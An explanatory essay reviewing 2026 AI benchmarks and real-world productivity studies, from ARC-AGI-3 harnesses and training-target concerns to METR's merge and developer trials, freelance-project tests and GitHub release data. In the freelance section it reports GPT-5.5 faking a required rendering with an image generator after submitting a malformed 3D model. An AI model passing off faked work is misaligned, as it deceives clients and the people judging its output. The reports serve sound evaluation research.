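Much of the improvement therefore came from tools and a method that people designed. How much the method matters is less clear. When Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games, replacing the program with written notes lowered its score from 72.9% to 58.8%. But Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, found smaller and less consistent differences between similar designs. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level without having to write such a program, and used 41% fewer actions than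 the human baseline. Rodionov warns that the model came out after the games, and that these designs haven't been tested on hidden games.

Some early failures also look like poor reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by two models that scored below 0.5%. In one game, Opus 4.7 recognized that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never used them together in a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout. Opus 4.7 also completed a level by luck while misunderstanding what a click did, then got stuck on the next level because of the same misunderstanding. Losing its reasoning after each move might lead a model to make some of these mistakes, but wouldn't easily explain mistaking one game for another.

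Comparisons under similar conditions show that the models improved too. On the official and Standard harnesses, which both rely on visible notes, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. With reasoning preserved and compaction turned on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

### Should an agent need a better harness?

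ARC Prize favors a minimal interface because it argues that scores achieved with a specialized harness reflect the intelligence of the people who built the harness. In an early experiment, researchers at Duke University designed a harness using three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on a different game stayed at 0%. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to solve the games without such help, and a shared interface makes it easier to compare companies' models.

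But this doesn't justify deleting a model's reasoning, since human testers could remember what they had been thinking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet now distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark, which he objects to, from general settings that every customer can use, which he accepts. He concedes that different settings could make comparisons between companies less equal, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

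The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a company choosing a model, because it will use the model with the developer's memory features. The Standard score is better evidence of whether a model can decide for itself what to write down.

### Did the games become a training target?

Developers of models released after March 2026 had seen the format and could have built thousands of similar games for training. Hiding the test games prevents a model from memorizing them, but not from training on similar ones.

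The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence that this happened. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

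Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a much lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. The results are consistent with either a general improvement or extra practice on games of this kind, and only the developers know how much the model practiced.

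When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, ARC Prize called Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but not proof of AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real-world problems.

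### DiG-bench: discovering rules in text

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar ability with 70 text games, 49 of them private. The player usually sees a short string of characters and chooses a one-character action. The rules can be strange; in one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games have a "creative mode" in which players can experiment without using up their limited steps. The score depends only on winning, so careful exploration in this mode doesn't lower it.

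At least one person beat each of the 70 games on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the original tests, won 50. To check whether the difficulty lay in finding the rules, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules but no advice on strategy. It won 69 games with the rules and 18 without. ARC-AGI-3 has no published test like this, so it's harder to tell how much of its difficulty comes from finding the rules.

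They also made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. It had scored 0.40% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. They suggest that the low score was partly due to difficulty reading the grids. However, the text versions are approximate copies, and their harness preserved Gemini's reasoning, so better memory could also explain the difference.

In the original tests, giving models coding tools didn't help. Opus 5 did no better on the hardest games in a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. More recently, Zeng and colleagues got better results with Schema, a harness that makes a model test its theories. They tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games at three reasoning settings. It won 11, 16 and 19 games with the basic harness, and 19, 20 and 21 with Schema. General coding tools may not help a model discover rules, while making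 it test its theories does. Astra's results on the private games would be better evidence, because harness designers can study the public ones.

Battleday and colleagues speculate that models do well on short games because developers now train them in so many environments that a new game often resembles a mix of familiar ones. If so, training in varied environments does transfer to new games, but those games are more familiar to the models than their designers intended.

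### EdgeBench: learning over 12 hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, uses much longer tasks. Agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and other fields. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours per task. Agents can test their work locally and submit it to a separate grader, which returns feedback based on hidden checks. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 39.0 after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12. The tests came before Opus 5 and Astra.

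An agent's best result can improve through luck alone if it makes enough attempts. To separate luck from learning, the ByteDance team ran Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is evidence that the agent used what it had learned earlier in the task.

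Memory mattered here too, but less than in ARC-AGI-3. Expanding Opus 4.8's context window from 200,000 to 1 million tokens added 5.8 points after 2 hours and 4.4 after 12. Agents could save notes and files in both cases, which probably made the smaller window less harmful.

Averaged over many tasks, scores closely follow this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the curve is. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 1 hour and β = 1, the agent would score 30 after 1 hour, 40 after 2 and about 55 after 12. Scores on single tasks don't follow the curve, since agents often get stuck for hours and then improve suddenly. Other S-shaped curves fit the averages almost as well, so the evidence for this formula is weak.

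The paper also estimates that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months, based on how much they improve in two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. But a newer model with a similar first score may already know more methods that it hasn't had time to try, and the improvement from trying them would look like faster learning.

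## Comparing benchmark scores with other tests and with real work

A new model usually scores higher than its predecessor on many benchmarks at once. It may have become more capable in general, or its developer may have trained it for each kind of test separately. In the second case, we should expect much less improvement on work the model wasn't trained to do.

### What the scores have in common

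*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, uses principal-component analysis to look for patterns in the scores. The method starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible without being correlated with the first.

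If two benchmarks have equally spread-out scores and a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component weights them equally and captures (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%, of the variation. With 20 unrelated benchmarks, it would capture only about 5%, plus a little from chance correlations.

In Epoch AI's data, the first principal component captured about half the variation in benchmark scores. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, has a weight of 0.23. Models that are good at science questions therefore also tend to be good at fixing bugs.

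The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work and computer use, including OSWorld, and its negative weights are on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

Some of the common variation may come from the method. Few models have scores on every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. The models also come from different years, and two unrelated skills could rise together because developers were improving both over that time. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

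### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so improving that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. If a model gets better at both spreadsheets and contract law, spreadsheet training might have helped with the law in the deep world, whereas the developer had to train the model on both in the contingent world.

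Benchmark scores would look about the same whether training in one skill transferred well to others or laboratories had to train each skill separately. Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" weak evidence for the second, "contingent" explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Laboratories' spending on specialized environments also fits that explanation, although they might buy these environments even if training transferred well.

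In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who manages reinforcement-learning products at the data company Scale AI, said that some generalization happens but has "fundamental limitations". He also said that models from different companies were diverging more than they had a year earlier. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the view that generalization is limited, since customers would need fewer environments if skills transferred easily.

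Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task they haven't trained on, then checking whether the results follow the first component. For example, researchers could invent a system of musical notation and test ten existing models on reading it. If the models that do best on other benchmarks also do best here, that would be evidence of a general ability. If the new scores are unrelated to the old ones, that would be evidence of separate abilities.

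Like transfer tests, these comparisons are difficult because outsiders don't know what models saw in training. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make general ability look weaker than it is. To avoid this, researchers should choose the tasks before they see any scores. The tasks also can't be so hard that every model fails. ARC-AGI-3 had this problem at first, and by the time models did well on it, developers could have spent months training them on similar games.

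### Sutskever's two students

In the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, was also puzzled. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug, and when he points that out, it apologizes again and brings back the first.

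He suggested that one possible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. Another is that researchers who want good scores at a model's release take ideas for training environments from the evaluations. If models also generalize poorly, their scores would rise much faster than their usefulness. Patel replied that the researchers, more than the models, may be the ones reward hacking.

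Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever argued that current models are like the first student because developers collect every available competition problem and then generate more.

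The analogy matches Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. It supports the claim that a high score after heavy practice is weaker evidence of general talent. But it doesn't show that the practice did any harm, or that a student who practised everything an employer needs would do badly at the job.

Patel raised that possibility himself, suggesting that developers could add environments that reward good judgement and useful applications as well as success in competitions. He also suggested looking for a training method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve in another, which is closer to what Sutskever thinks is missing. Epoch AI says models could in principle be trained on almost everything, but in the contingent world developers would have to pay for every improvement.

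Patel also questioned the comparison with the second student, because training on internet text might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in many fields. Sutskever answered that such training benefits from an enormous amount of natural data, but that it's hard to know how a model relies on that data. He still thought models generalize much worse than people.

### Other reasons for failure at work

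A model with high scores might be less useful at work for reasons other than poor generalization. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its tasks in the clone of the expense application, but a company's accounts department approves only half of its reports. The agent may lack context, such as the company's special code for conference travel. The department may have an unstated standard, such as keeping descriptions short. The agent may also be unreliable over long tasks, handling 5 receipts well but losing track after 40.

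The department may also have only one person to approve reports, which would limit the number of finished claims even if the agent's work were perfect. If most employees still file their own expenses, the agent will have little effect on the company's costs. Better training might fix the first three problems, although a written style guide might fix the second more cheaply. Training would do little about slow review or slow adoption.

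### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026) studied whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects it was written for. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the benchmark's projects. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, adjusted approval rates were 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's similarly adjusted pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, the reviewers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

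Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. The tests missed these failures of skill, and OpenAI's audits found similar weaknesses in the tests. Other patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. A contributor who knew the conventions might have avoided these problems. Human developers can also usually revise a patch after a review, while the agents had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

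Newer models did produce better patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the approval rate barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

METR estimates that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much of the code was ready to merge, but weak evidence that the gap was growing. It tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't measure the gap for 2026 models.

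### Do developers work faster?

METR has also measured how AI tools affect experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) compares the first trial, from early 2025, with a second that began in August 2025:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
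|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The early slowdown surprised METR, because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. One explanation, suggested by the merge study, is that a developer may have to rewrite a patch even if it passes the tests. The developers also knew their projects well and may have had context that the AI tools lacked. The completion times alone can't show whether the tools lacked context or skill.

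In the second trial, both groups worked faster with AI on average, but both confidence intervals include zero change. METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the kind that would have shown the largest gains.

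*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, finds speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement, though its conversations with developers also suggest that AI helped more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Surveys avoid some of these problems but depend on people's judgement of their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For example, AI might let a researcher quickly build an interactive dashboard that adds little to the project.

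On one question about value, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. This supports the view that the tools have improved, but the size of the gains is doubtful. Participants in METR's early 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points. In the survey, seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

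### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on paid freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

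| Agent | Share of projects acceptable |
|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results date from July 2026. (Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5. According to The Decoder, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model.)

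The best score is now more than six times as high as at launch, but better models don't account for all of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer agents had stronger harnesses, with access to over 30 professional programs. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from $30 at launch. A second agent also criticized each result, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Customers can use the same methods, so the improvement is real, but we can't tell how much of it would remain with the old setup.

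Missing context and slow adoption are unlikely to explain most of the failures. Agents received the client's brief and all the necessary files, and the benchmark excludes work that requires talking to the client. In an analysis of failures by the earlier agents, 45.6% involved poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, which suggests a lack of skill. About 36% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early, and 18% involved technical problems, such as corrupt files. The second agent was meant to catch such mistakes, because agents tend to rate their own work too highly.

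Judging the results also takes skill. One project required a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed model, then faked the picture with an image generator. A judge who never opened the model could easily have missed this. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. Human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but its acceptance rates greatly overstated how much work the agents could do.

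These results are some evidence against a strong version of Sutskever's argument. The projects are varied and all but ten are private, so developers couldn't have raised the scores just by training on them, though they may have trained on similar work. The agents' successes also don't look much like the result of a single ability. Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could finish some hours-long art or coding jobs in minutes, but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

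OpenAI's GDPval also compares models' work with professionals' work on tasks from a range of occupations. On a version called GDPval-AA v2, Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 Elo, more than 100 points above Fable 5, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Elo ratings come from comparing competitors in pairs. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons with the lower-rated model.

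The rating therefore shows which model does better work, but not how often a client would accept it. METR suspects that GDPval-AA scores, like SWE-bench scores, can overstate usefulness in practice. Automated grading is also a weakness, since GDPval's own automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is the best model for professional work, but the July RLI results came too early to include it.

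### Open-ended research

The freelance projects have a clear brief and a finished example for comparison. In research, an agent also has to decide which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

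Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to GPUs. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed faults in their GPU environments, though people had to repair one bug in the harness. Before the test, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' literature reviews also impressed the researchers, who thought the agents' first ideas were similar to their own.

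The agents then abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the poor results. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the original researchers had worked for months, but one agent first declared its paper finished when it still had 3.5 hours left and its own reviewer had given the paper a failing grade.

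Unstated standards don't explain much either, because the agents had the conference's review form and could get feedback from AI reviewers, which identified many of the same faults as Kirgis and colleagues did. The agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement about what makes research publishable and to a lack of creativity. The agents also didn't reliably follow instructions over several days, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

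This was a small test, and the authors knew that an AI agent had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. They haven't yet tested Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The result fits Sutskever's concern that success at well-defined tasks doesn't bring good judgement, though it can't show whether training on such tasks caused the weakness.

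### More code, but not many more releases

A company may not produce much more even when AI speeds up individual tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. Together, these raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

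The 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases don't cover quite the same tools. The release figure leaves out agents that work on their own because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, which is still almost five times the increase in releases.

Some of the increase in commits may reflect enthusiasm, because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. To check this, Demirer and colleagues also measured activity after developers adopted two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside a developer, so enthusiasm is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

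The tools also improved. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside a developer raised them by 109% and 20%. The effect of these agents grew as new models came out, which is further evidence that models became more useful in practice as their scores rose. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code but hardly changed among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex. Different kinds of developers may have chosen each tool, so this difference doesn't show that one works better.

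Demirer and colleagues think human work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, limits output. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review at most 12. If AI triples the number of changes to 30, the team can still accept only 12, an increase of 20%. Their model of software production fits this explanation. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code can replace very little of the human work that follows.

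But a lack of skill could also contribute to the bottleneck, because badly written code takes longer to review. The data don't directly measure code quality, so they can't show how much of the delay is due to slow review and how much to poor code.

The number of new apps rose in three of four online software marketplaces, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps are worse or people need more time to discover them.

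The gap between code and releases may shrink as agents take over more of the later work. Autonomous agents already raise the number of proposed changes by 72%, more than twice their effect on commits. But someone still has to review those changes, and if the new apps have few users because they aren't very good, faster review would mostly produce more apps like them.
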